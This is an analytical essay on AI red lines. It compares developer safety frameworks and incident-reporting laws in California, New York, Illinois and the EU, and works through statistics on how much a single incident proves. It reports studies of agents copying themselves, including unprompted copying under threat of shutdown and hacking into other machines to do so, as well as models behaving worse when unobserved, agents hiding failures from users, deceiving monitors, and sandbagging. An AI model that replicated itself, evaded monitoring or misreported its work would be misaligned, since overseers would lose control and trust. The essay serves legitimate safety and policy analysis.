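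A related experiment found a much larger effect. The researchers tried to talk models into giving harmful answers over several turns of conversation. With DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they succeeded 13% of the time when the model was told it was under observation and 35% when it was told it was not. They assigned the experiment to the category of uncontrolled AI research, regarded the result as a moderate risk, and concluded that no model had crossed even the category's yellow line, which is the first warning level.

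Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in February 2026 with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They added a self-replication scenario in which an agent faces persistent threats of termination, to see whether it would copy itself or gather resources to survive. On deception, they found that when just 1–5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects as well. Reducing the share of flawed data improved honesty only slightly.

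If a few bad examples can make a model dishonest across subjects, even a single lie about a trivial matter could reflect a broader fault, so the developer has reason to test the model on other subjects before dismissing the lie.

Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform, and in August 2026 its newsletter reported that "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". An index can show that a whole generation of models has become riskier, which no single incident could, but it is less useful for deciding what to do with a particular agent after it has acted.

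### Why developers prefer to judge the whole

Developers have a good reason not to treat one event as decisive. The danger from a system depends on its capabilities, its safeguards and where it runs, so the same event can indicate very different levels of danger. For example, an agent might try to copy itself in one session out of 1,000. In a sealed laboratory that runs 1,000 sessions, it would make one attempt and fail. In a product with 10 million sessions a day and a monitor that stops 99 attempts in 100, about 100 copies would escape every day.

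A model that could take over a poorly defended network at a criminal's request is more dangerous than a weaker one that once copied itself in a test folder, even though only the weaker model has crossed a red line. A rule based only on observed acts would withdraw the weaker model and leave the stronger one on sale. Capability thresholds might identify the stronger model before it acts.

But this argument supports using capability thresholds and risk assessments to decide which systems need protection. It is less convincing as a reason to have no fixed response to a violation. If a system makes an unapproved copy of itself, that casts doubt on the risk assessment. Without a fixed response, the developer would be asking the people who made the assessment whether they still believe it, when a halt would be expensive.

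Under those conditions, a developer making an overall judgment can excuse almost anything. If an agent copied itself, the developer can say that the test environment was unrealistic. If the environment was realistic, it can say that the monitors caught the copying, or, if they missed it, that no harm followed. Each of these may be a fair point in a particular case, but a developer that has not said beforehand which observations would change its mind can always find one that applies.

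The developers' revisions give the objection some support. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". After the April 2025 update, it would consider releasing one with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its lead over competitors, and xAI replaced a number with a judgment. These changes show that a developer can revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, but they do not prove bad faith. Experts disagreed about OpenAI's change, and some praised the company for publishing the new policy voluntarily.

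A numerical threshold is not enough by itself, as xAI's experience shows. Its limit on lying was clear, public and easy to check, but so loose and so remote from the real danger that dropping it probably reduced safety very little. Under the 2025 frameworks, an outsider with access to the model could have run MASK and shown that xAI had broken its own rule. Under the June 2026 framework, the outsider would have to show that xAI's overall judgment was unreasonable, which is much harder. That difficulty is in tension with the Seoul promise that somebody should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

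Before a series of tests, a developer could write down which events would suspend the tests and which would reopen the risk assessment. This would commit the developer to a temporary stop while leaving the final decision to its discretion.

The table sets out how each framework deals with the behaviors most relevant to red lines.

| Framework | Behavior | Measure | Count | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
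| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Research on ability and, for the last two, propensity | No threshold | Further study and tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Misbehavior in general | Overall risk | Judged case by case | Treatment in a risk report |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Stealth and situational awareness | Ability | One act is evidence | Mitigations if the model attains the level |
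| xAI, August and December 2025 | Lying under pressure | Rate on MASK | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No deployment at or above the limit |
| xAI, June 2026 | Loss of control | Overall judgment | No number | Possible re-evaluation or shutdown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025) | Replication, strategic deception | Ability, environment and source of threat | Depends on the test | Stronger controls in yellow, suspension in red |

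### One copy in 1,000 runs, by developer

If the agent in the test case belonged to OpenAI, its unapproved copy would not cross any threshold in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*. Staff would presumably investigate the copy as an incident, and it would weaken any claim that the model reliably follows instructions. At Anthropic, the copy would be evidence for the next risk report, in which the company would have to explain why it happened and whether it changes the overall risk. Google DeepMind would want to know whether the agent had hidden what it was doing.

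The only numerical limit on loss of control in xAI's 2025 frameworks measured lying, so the copy would not have counted towards it. If the agent had then told its tester that no copy existed, that lie would not have counted either, because it was not an answer to a MASK question. Under the June 2026 framework, xAI could treat the copy as a serious incident, re-evaluate the model or shut it down, but would not have to do any of these.

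The Shanghai researchers would check whether the agent had deployed a complete, running replica. If it had, the copy would be good evidence that the model belongs in the yellow zone, where the developer would need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. One contained copy would probably not be enough to put the model in the red zone if a red line means an unacceptable outcome.

For several of these developers, how the agent reached the second machine could matter more than the copy. The agent needed little skill if the tester had left a password in a shared folder. But if it found an unknown flaw in the machine's software and exploited it without help, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both have to consider whether the model had reached one of their thresholds for cyberattacks, even if the agent had copied nothing.

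## One incident as a reason to report or investigate

Most developers' frameworks let the company decide what a single event means and whether to tell outsiders about it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois limit that choice by requiring developers of the largest AI models to report even a single event of certain kinds to the government. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept a similar duty.

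One incident is enough to trigger these requirements, but the consequence is a report, and nobody has to decide first that the system is unsafe. The conditions are also strict enough that, in all three states, an agent could copy itself without approval and its developer might not have to report it.

### California: deception before anyone is hurt

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group that recommended incident reporting, among other measures.

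The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report "any critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
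- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", under two further conditions

The first three require actual harm, so deception is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt. The harm requirement was a late change, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, which attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to new amendments. A California State Assembly analysis also lists the narrowing of some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

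The word "any" means that one incident is enough. The deception clause is slightly less clear, because "a frontier model that uses" deceptive techniques could describe a habit. But a report must include the date of the incident, which suggests that the clause covers single incidents. Unlike the deception clause in the Beijing statement, it does not require consistent deception. It does require an attempt to get around controls or monitoring, so an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task has probably not triggered it.

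The first condition is that the deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" is deception of the developer, so the exemption covers only tests designed to bring out such deception. It would not apply if a model disabled a log to hide that it had cheated on a test of how well it writes software.

The second condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

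This condition makes the model's capabilities relevant again. Deleting a log hardly shows an increased risk of mass casualties if the model is weak, but it might if the model can break into power stations. Two developers could therefore see identical behavior and only one would have to report it.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal that the public can also use.

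The Office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but the reporting section gives it no power to halt a model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. The enacted law does not list this among the required contents of transparency reports, so the Office could receive a report without knowing whether the developer can stop the model.

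### New York and Illinois: a broad trigger abandoned

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, listed as safety incidents a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", an escape of the model's weights, and a critical failure of controls. An event counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt, and tests were not exempt.

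That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January replaces the broad definition with California's four categories almost word for word. Autonomous behavior now counts only if it causes injury or catastrophic harm, or involves deception that meets both of California's conditions.

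The amendment kept the duty to report but removed a ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed the New York attorney general's power under the act to seek an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release.

New York's deadline is shorter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a developer to report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. As in California, the developer must disclose an imminent risk to life within 24 hours. The office may also adopt further reporting requirements, which might cover less serious events.

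Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act repeats the four categories and requires a report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Three of the four categories require harm that has already happened, although the Daily Herald describes the requirement as covering incidents that "could cause harm".

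### The EU code: escape before anyone is hurt

The European Commission released the code of practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter is only for companies with the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has published the text as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

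Signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on what happened:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

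The EU's five-day category includes "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", meaning their removal from secure storage, even if nobody is injured. In California, the removal of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. However, a model that deceives its developer without causing harm can trigger a report in California, while such deception is not on the EU list.

If several similar incidents happen close together, a signatory may combine them in one report, but it must meet the deadline for the first, which confirms that one incident is enough to require a report. Signatories must also report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved, so they cannot wait for proof.

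The code requires signatories to investigate an incident as well as report it. While the incident is unresolved, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must analyze the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a set of draft guidelines, points out that the EU's AI Act imposes no duty to report ordinary incidents. But under the code, a signatory may have to reassess a model after a near miss that seriously undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The near miss can involve "a similar model", so an escape at one company could require a competitor to reassess its own model.

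The code gives propensities a secondary role in that assessment. Signatories test both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and they monitor both after release. But they must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and only "may additionally" consider propensities. A company that found its model had become more inclined to escape could therefore have to update its report to the AI Office without moving the model to a higher tier.

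If the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". One event can therefore lead to a recall, but only after the signatory reassesses the overall risk. Signatories must also describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. A company could name one unapproved copy outside its test network as such a condition, but the code does not require this.

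Joining the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can take enforcement action, including recalls, from 2 August 2026.

The table compares the state laws with the code on the five questions that every red line has to answer.

| Question | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
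|---|---|---|
| What does the text cover? | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk, and other events that cause harm | Listed harms, and serious security breaches such as self-exfiltration |
| How many occurrences does it take? | One | One |
| Do events in tests count? | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | Yes, since the duty covers development as well as use |
| Who decides? | The developer at first, and a court if the state sues | The signatory at first, under the AI Office's supervision |
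| What follows? | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states | A report within two to 15 days, an investigation and possibly a new risk assessment |

### Why lawmakers can accept a lower bar for reporting

A mistaken report costs much less than a mistaken shutdown. Suppose ten systems each have a first incident, and nine of the incidents turn out to be harmless. If a report costs $50,000 in staff time and a shutdown costs $20 million in lost sales, shutting down all ten systems would cost $200 million. Reporting all ten incidents and shutting down only the dangerous system would cost $20.5 million.

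Treating one incident as a reason to report or investigate works only if someone identifies the dangerous system in time. Fifteen days is long enough to study a copy on a locked test machine but far too long if the copy is spreading across the internet. A duty to report is therefore a poor substitute for stopping an agent that is still doing damage. It is more useful for deciding what to do about the model once the developer has contained the agent.

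Regulators can also see patterns that no single company can. If ten developers each observe one unapproved copy in a year, each can reasonably dismiss it as a fluke. An agency that reads all ten reports might notice that eight of the agents had used the same software tool. Competitors have little reason to share this information, and governments and companies in Paris went no further than recognizing the value of sharing it. California's legislators write in SB 53's findings that developers' existing disclosures are not consistent enough, and that timely reports help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

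Legislators who know little about a technology may also prefer to collect evidence before they restrict it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation "without freezing" the technology. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared AI to cars and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. The comparison supports reporting but does not rule out stopping particular systems, since governments also ground aircraft.

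Signatories of the EU code "recognise that the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should also make incidents easier to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the code also requires a root-cause analysis, and a regulator would find it hard to ignore the findings.

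The three states keep incident reports out of public records, which makes companies more willing to report frankly but leaves outsiders with little to examine. The agencies will publish anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies train models of this size, an agency may have to omit most of the useful details to hide which one filed a report.

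### What the laws leave out

The exemption for elicited deception could exclude most of the evidence, because researchers look for deception largely by designing tests to provoke it. According to METR's guide to the rules, behavior in such tests does not count under the deception clause. A model could deceive its developer in 400 of 1,000 such tests without triggering a report, although a single deception during ordinary coding might trigger one.

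One argument for the exemption is that without it, a developer that runs thousands of deception tests would have to consider filing a report after each successful deception. That would discourage careful testing, as a recall rule might. The government also receives the results by other routes. In California, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

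This is a good reason not to treat every provoked lie as an emergency, but a summary can easily omit the one run that should worry people. The EU code handles this better by requiring signatories to give the AI Office any run that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, however rare the behavior was. They must also provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but five samples would have only a 0.5% chance of including one particular run out of 1,000. State lawmakers could keep their exemption and require the summaries to include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

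A second weakness is that the developer makes the first decision about what qualifies. California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company that classifies an event as a software bug can claim it never discovered an incident. Hochul's memo similarly tied New York's 72-hour deadline to a determination that an incident had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

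New York's final text partly solves this problem, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company can no longer delay reporting just by postponing a meeting, but it can still argue that the facts did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and a court might find that hard to refute.

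The fines are also small. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the 2025 version. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of revenue.

Employees may be a stronger check than fines. SB 53's whistleblower provisions, as FindLaw reproduces them, use a slightly wider definition of an incident, under which removing model weights also counts if it damages property. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their published frameworks, including their processes for identifying incidents. An auditor could discover that staff had reclassified an escape as a bug, but would have little chance of finding an escape that nobody had logged.

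### The one copy, in a test and in use

If the agent in the test case hides nothing and nobody is hurt, the developer has nothing to report in California, New York or Illinois, however many copies of itself the agent makes.

The answer could change if the agent deceived the developer's monitoring system to make the copy. The exemption applies only if the tests were designed to see whether agents would do that, so it would not cover tests of office work or tests of replication that were not meant to provoke deception. Without the exemption, the developer would have to decide whether the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is more likely if the agent is a skilled hacker.

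Under the EU code, reporting depends mainly on whether the model's weights left secure storage. If they reached an outside machine, the signatory should report a self-exfiltration within five days, even though it happened in a test. If both machines were inside a sealed test network, the signatory could argue that there was no serious breach. If the agent copied only the software that sends requests to the model, no weights moved. Either of the last two cases could still be a near miss that requires a new risk assessment.

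Suppose the agent is working for a customer and copies itself to another company's server. The exemption for tests would not apply, but the state laws would still require a report only if there was injury, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer. Deceiving only the customer would not count. If the agent disguised the transfer to get past the developer's monitor, and the catastrophic-risk condition were met, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the developer lost control of the copy and it disabled a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient, that one event would be reportable in all three states even without deception.

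An EU signatory would find it harder to justify not reporting this incident than the laboratory one, because weights on a stranger's server have clearly left secure storage. It would have to report to the AI Office within five days, or two if the copy seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It could keep selling the agent during the investigation unless it concluded that the risk was unacceptable. Under the state laws' reporting rules, the developer could report the incident and keep selling the agent without assessing whether the risk was acceptable.

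## How much one observed instance proves

If an agent makes one unapproved copy of itself, that is good evidence that it could do so again, but much weaker evidence of how often it would, or of whether customers who use the same model should expect the same behavior.

### Proof of ability

If a red line on replication covers what a system is "able to" do, as the Beijing line does, one verified copy is enough to show that the system has crossed it, at least under the conditions of that run. Failed attempts don't show that the system hasn't crossed the line, because it might have succeeded with better tools, a different prompt or one more attempt.

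The Beijing red line on deception covers systems that can deceive "consistently", so the number of trials a tester needs depends on the success rate that word implies. If regulators read it as more than half the time, five successful deceptions in five attempts would be fairly convincing, because a system that succeeds only half the time would do this in about 3% of such tests. If they read it as more than nine times in ten, a tester would need 29 successes in a row for similar confidence.

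A single success may come from luck and not ability. An agent might guess one password on its first attempt but be unable to guess the next. The difference matters less for a red line than it seems, because an agent that can try thousands of passwords doesn't need to be good at guessing.

### Agents that researchers told to copy themselves

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai said in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had crossed that line. They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which anyone could download. They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and gave it no further help. In ten trials each, the Llama agent made a working copy five times and the Qwen agent nine times. Neither agent refused in any trial. In one failed trial, an agent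 shut down its own model because it had identified the model as a possible obstacle to the copy.

The researchers argued that the success rates made chance an unlikely explanation. Chance was already unlikely because the task could take more than 30 steps.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports tests from March 2025 in which 32 systems had ten trials each. It counts a system as able to self-replicate if it succeeded at least once, and 11 did. One success is enough to show that a system has the ability, but ten failures are weak evidence that the other 21 lack it. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten trials, so among 21 such systems, at least one would probably appear incapable.

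The claim that these systems crossed a red line is open to two objections. The researchers had asked for the copies, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would make one that nobody wanted. The agents also faced few obstacles. In the second study, the researchers gave each agent the credentials for the target machine, and the rest of the task was largely moving files, installing software and starting programs. The results are good evidence that the agents are skilled at copying, but weak evidence that they could copy themselves against the wishes of whoever controls the machines, which is what "without approval" seems to mean.

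The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, breaks replication into skills such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests in AISI's RepliBench suite. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

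Success at one stage does not prove that a system can complete the whole sequence. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute cautions that its tests are simplified, and it judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Tests in 2026 covered more of the sequence. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. An agent built on Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, depending on the type of weakness in the target. A newer Qwen model reached 33% despite being smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, but these two copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. On a strict reading of "copy itself", their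 successes would not cross the line, although an agent that can do this could presumably install its own weights if it had the files.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, criticized the study. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly", noted that the researchers had planted the weaknesses, and expected that a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes leaving its network. His objection limits the conditions under which AI can self-replicate but does not refute that it can.

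In October 2026, Anthropic reported results from simplified tests with some security steps removed. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole process, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete it.

If one success against a weak or undefended machine is enough, many models have crossed the red line on self-replication, including some that anyone can download. A red line based on ability therefore needs to specify which defenses a system must be unable to overcome. Otherwise, one success shows that a system has crossed the line but does little to help a regulator decide which systems to stop.

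### Agents that nobody told to copy themselves

There is less evidence of what agents do on their own initiative. In one trial in the March 2025 study, the Fudan researchers gave an agent a file explaining that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to a new server. This proves that an agent can copy itself without being explicitly told to. But the researchers describe a single trial, which is not enough to usefully estimate how often this happens, and a request to keep the system running is a fairly strong hint to make a copy.

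Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure agents' tendency to replicate themselves. They gave agents based on 21 models a service to run on a group of computers, with ten trials in each scenario. In one scenario, an agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose. Nobody told it to replicate, but starting more instances of itself was an obvious solution. The researchers counted how often an agent started more instances than the job required.

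Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. The Qwen agent made too many copies every time, while the Claude agent never did. One trial of each would have shown that both could replicate, but not how often either made too many copies. Ten trials were enough to distinguish the two models, but not to show that Claude Sonnet 4 never makes too many, because a model that does so a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of getting through ten trials without doing it.

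The researchers then ran a version in which the instructions also forbade the agents to use the group's computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from nine successful replications in ten trials to two. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten. Judged by a rule against excess copies, it was among the best models in the study, but it broke a rule against copies its instructions did not permit in every trial. However, its instructions conflicted, since it also had to keep the service running, and the copies stayed on computers it had been given to manage.

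AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. The strength of such evidence depends on the number of runs and on how many cases the search would have missed.

### The rate behind one copy

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of producing an unapproved copy, and that no run affects another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all of n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one copy is therefore:

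1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the test case, one copy in 1,000 runs suggests a rate of 0.1%. But the exact 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or one copy in 40,000 runs to one in 180. The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom.

This makes a rate threshold hard to enforce with a test of that size. If a developer may release an agent that produces no more than one copy in 1,000 runs, an agent whose true rate is twice the limit would still pass the test about 41% of the time.

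One event is much more informative about claims of extreme rarity. If the developer had said that its agent copies itself in only one run in a million, the chance of seeing a copy in 1,000 runs would have been 0.1%. Either something very unlikely has happened or the claim does not hold for these runs. The regulator would be right to reject the claim without waiting for another copy, even though it would not know the true rate.

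Waiting for a second copy would help mainly by raising the bottom of the range. If the agent had copied itself twice in the 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 0.024% to 0.72%. The lowest plausible rate would be ten times as high as after one copy, while the highest would have risen by less than a third. The second copy would matter to a developer that considers one copy in 10,000 runs unacceptable, because after the first, the rate could still have been below that level.

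Even if a model never copies itself in a test, its true rate of self-replication could be substantial. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million clean runs. The same calculation for AISI's 2,700 transcripts gives an upper limit of about 0.11% for deliberate underperformance, if the runs were independent and the search could not miss a case. If the search missed half the cases, the limit would double. AISI acknowledges that models might underperform in ways its monitors cannot detect.

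### From a thousand tests to millions of tasks

A behavior that is too rare to appear in testing can still happen repeatedly in a popular product. If an agent copies itself in one task in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 tests will show no copying. Over 10 million customer tasks, the developer should expect about ten copies, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000.

A rule that stops a system after one copy is therefore most likely to stop widely used systems, even if they are more reliable than their competitors. Suppose a second agent copies itself in one task in 10,000 but has done only 1,000 tasks. It is 100 times as likely as the first agent to copy itself in any given task, yet there is a 90% chance that it has not yet done so. The rule would probably leave it running, though it would almost certainly stop the first agent.

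Whether that is unfair depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to identify badly made systems, it identifies the wrong system. But if a single escaped copy could do great harm, ten copies from a reliable agent are worse than none from an unreliable one, and the public is better off if the popular agent stops. A developer that wants 10 million customers can reasonably face a stricter standard per task than one that wants 1,000.

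The rule also penalizes close monitoring, just as a recall rule penalizes careful testing. If an agent copies itself in one task in a million on average and has done a million tasks, a developer whose monitor catches every copy has a 63% chance of detecting at least one, while a developer whose monitor catches one in ten has about a 10% chance. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for monitoring alongside the rule.

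### Real copies and false alarms

The discussion so far assumes that every event is real, but a developer usually starts with an alarm, which may be false. Suppose a monitor catches every unapproved copy but also raises a false alarm in one task out of 100,000. Over 10 million tasks with ten real copies, it would raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

The proportion of false alarms would be the same in a small test of the same agent. If the copying rate is one in a million, an alarm in any single run is ten times as likely to be false as true before anyone checks the logs. A rule that withdrew the product after one alarm would usually withdraw it when the agent had not copied itself, so the rule has to apply to confirmed events.

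If a product that handles 10 million tasks a day raises 110 alarms a day, and each alarm takes an investigator four hours to check, the developer would need about 55 people working eight-hour days to keep up. The developer would probably be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would let some real copies go unnoticed.

When a model copies itself, it leaves files and running programs as evidence. Deliberate underperformance is harder to establish because an investigator has to work out why the model did badly. AISI found that its monitors raised more false alarms on a complex task because they sometimes misclassified honest mistakes as deliberate. Even a careful reading of one flagged transcript may never confirm that the model underperformed on purpose.

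### Runs that share a cause

The formula assumes that every run has the same probability of a copy and that the runs are independent. Most real tests meet neither condition, because testers usually write a limited number of tasks and repeat them. If the 1,000 runs consist of ten repetitions of 100 tasks, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on the task, the tester has made only 100 independent observations. Seeing no copies would then support an upper limit of about 3%, ten times the limit for 1,000 independent runs.

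Counting instances can also greatly overstate how often an agent copies itself elsewhere. If a faulty setting in the test environment gave 50 agents access to an outside machine on the same afternoon, all 50 might copy themselves there, but these would not be 50 independent events. Copies can make further copies, so the number found depends partly on how long the first one ran before anyone noticed.

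Published incidents are also hard to interpret because people rarely report tests in which nothing happened. If 100 teams each ran 1,000 tests of an agent that copies itself once in a million runs, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one team saw a copy. To anyone who did not know about the other 99 teams, that result would look like strong evidence that the agent was unsafe. A regulator should therefore ask how many runs all the teams made, including those that saw no incident.

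Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, drop the assumption of a single probability. They give each query its own elicitation probability, meaning the chance that one response to that query shows the behavior. The chance of at least one event in n different queries is then:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few dangerous queries can account for most of this total. The researchers try to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a set larger than the one they tested. They convert each query's probability p of producing the behavior into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in a small set. They then fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend it to make a forecast for the larger set. Developers can use the method even if no query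 in the small set produced the behavior, as long as they can measure how close each query came.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems but too imprecise for a rule that distinguishes one event in 1,000 from one in 500.

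The researchers also used 100,000 sets of instructions to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which the bad option involved seeking power, preserving itself or moving its own weights. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the small set had made the bad option more likely than the good one. These cases matter most because a developer that has already seen the behavior has less need of a forecast.

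The researchers have not shown that their method can predict unapproved copying in real products. They acknowledge that choosing an answer to a question about moving weights is very different from moving them. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that customers' queries would resemble the test queries. An attacker searching for a dangerous query would violate that assumption.

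Still, the idea that each query has its own probability suggests that the developer in the test case should next repeat the exact task that led to the copy. If 100 repetitions produce no further copies, the task is probably not especially dangerous. If they produce 50, the original rate of one in 1,000 largely reflects how often the tester happened to use that task. The risk in use then depends on how often customers set similar tasks. If one customer task in 10,000 is similar, 10 million tasks would lead to about 500 copies. The developer would learn more from these 100 runs than from another 1,000 varied ones, because it already knows that this task can lead to a copy.

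### Deception in a large share of runs

Unapproved copying seems to be rare outside tests that encourage it, but researchers find deception so often that the first instance hardly distinguishes one model from another. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports on agents that conceal their failures from users. In one task, the agents could not open a file they needed. Kimi-K2 guessed or simulated an answer instead of admitting the failure in 97.5% of runs. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 27.5%, but a tester would still have a 96% chance of seeing at least one deception in ten runs.

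For behavior this common, a rate is more informative than a first occurrence. A rule that stopped a system at its first deception of this kind would have stopped every model in that task almost immediately. That may be a reason to stop them all, but the rule wouldn't help a regulator choose between them, because it treats a model that reports most of its failures the same as one that hides nearly all of them.

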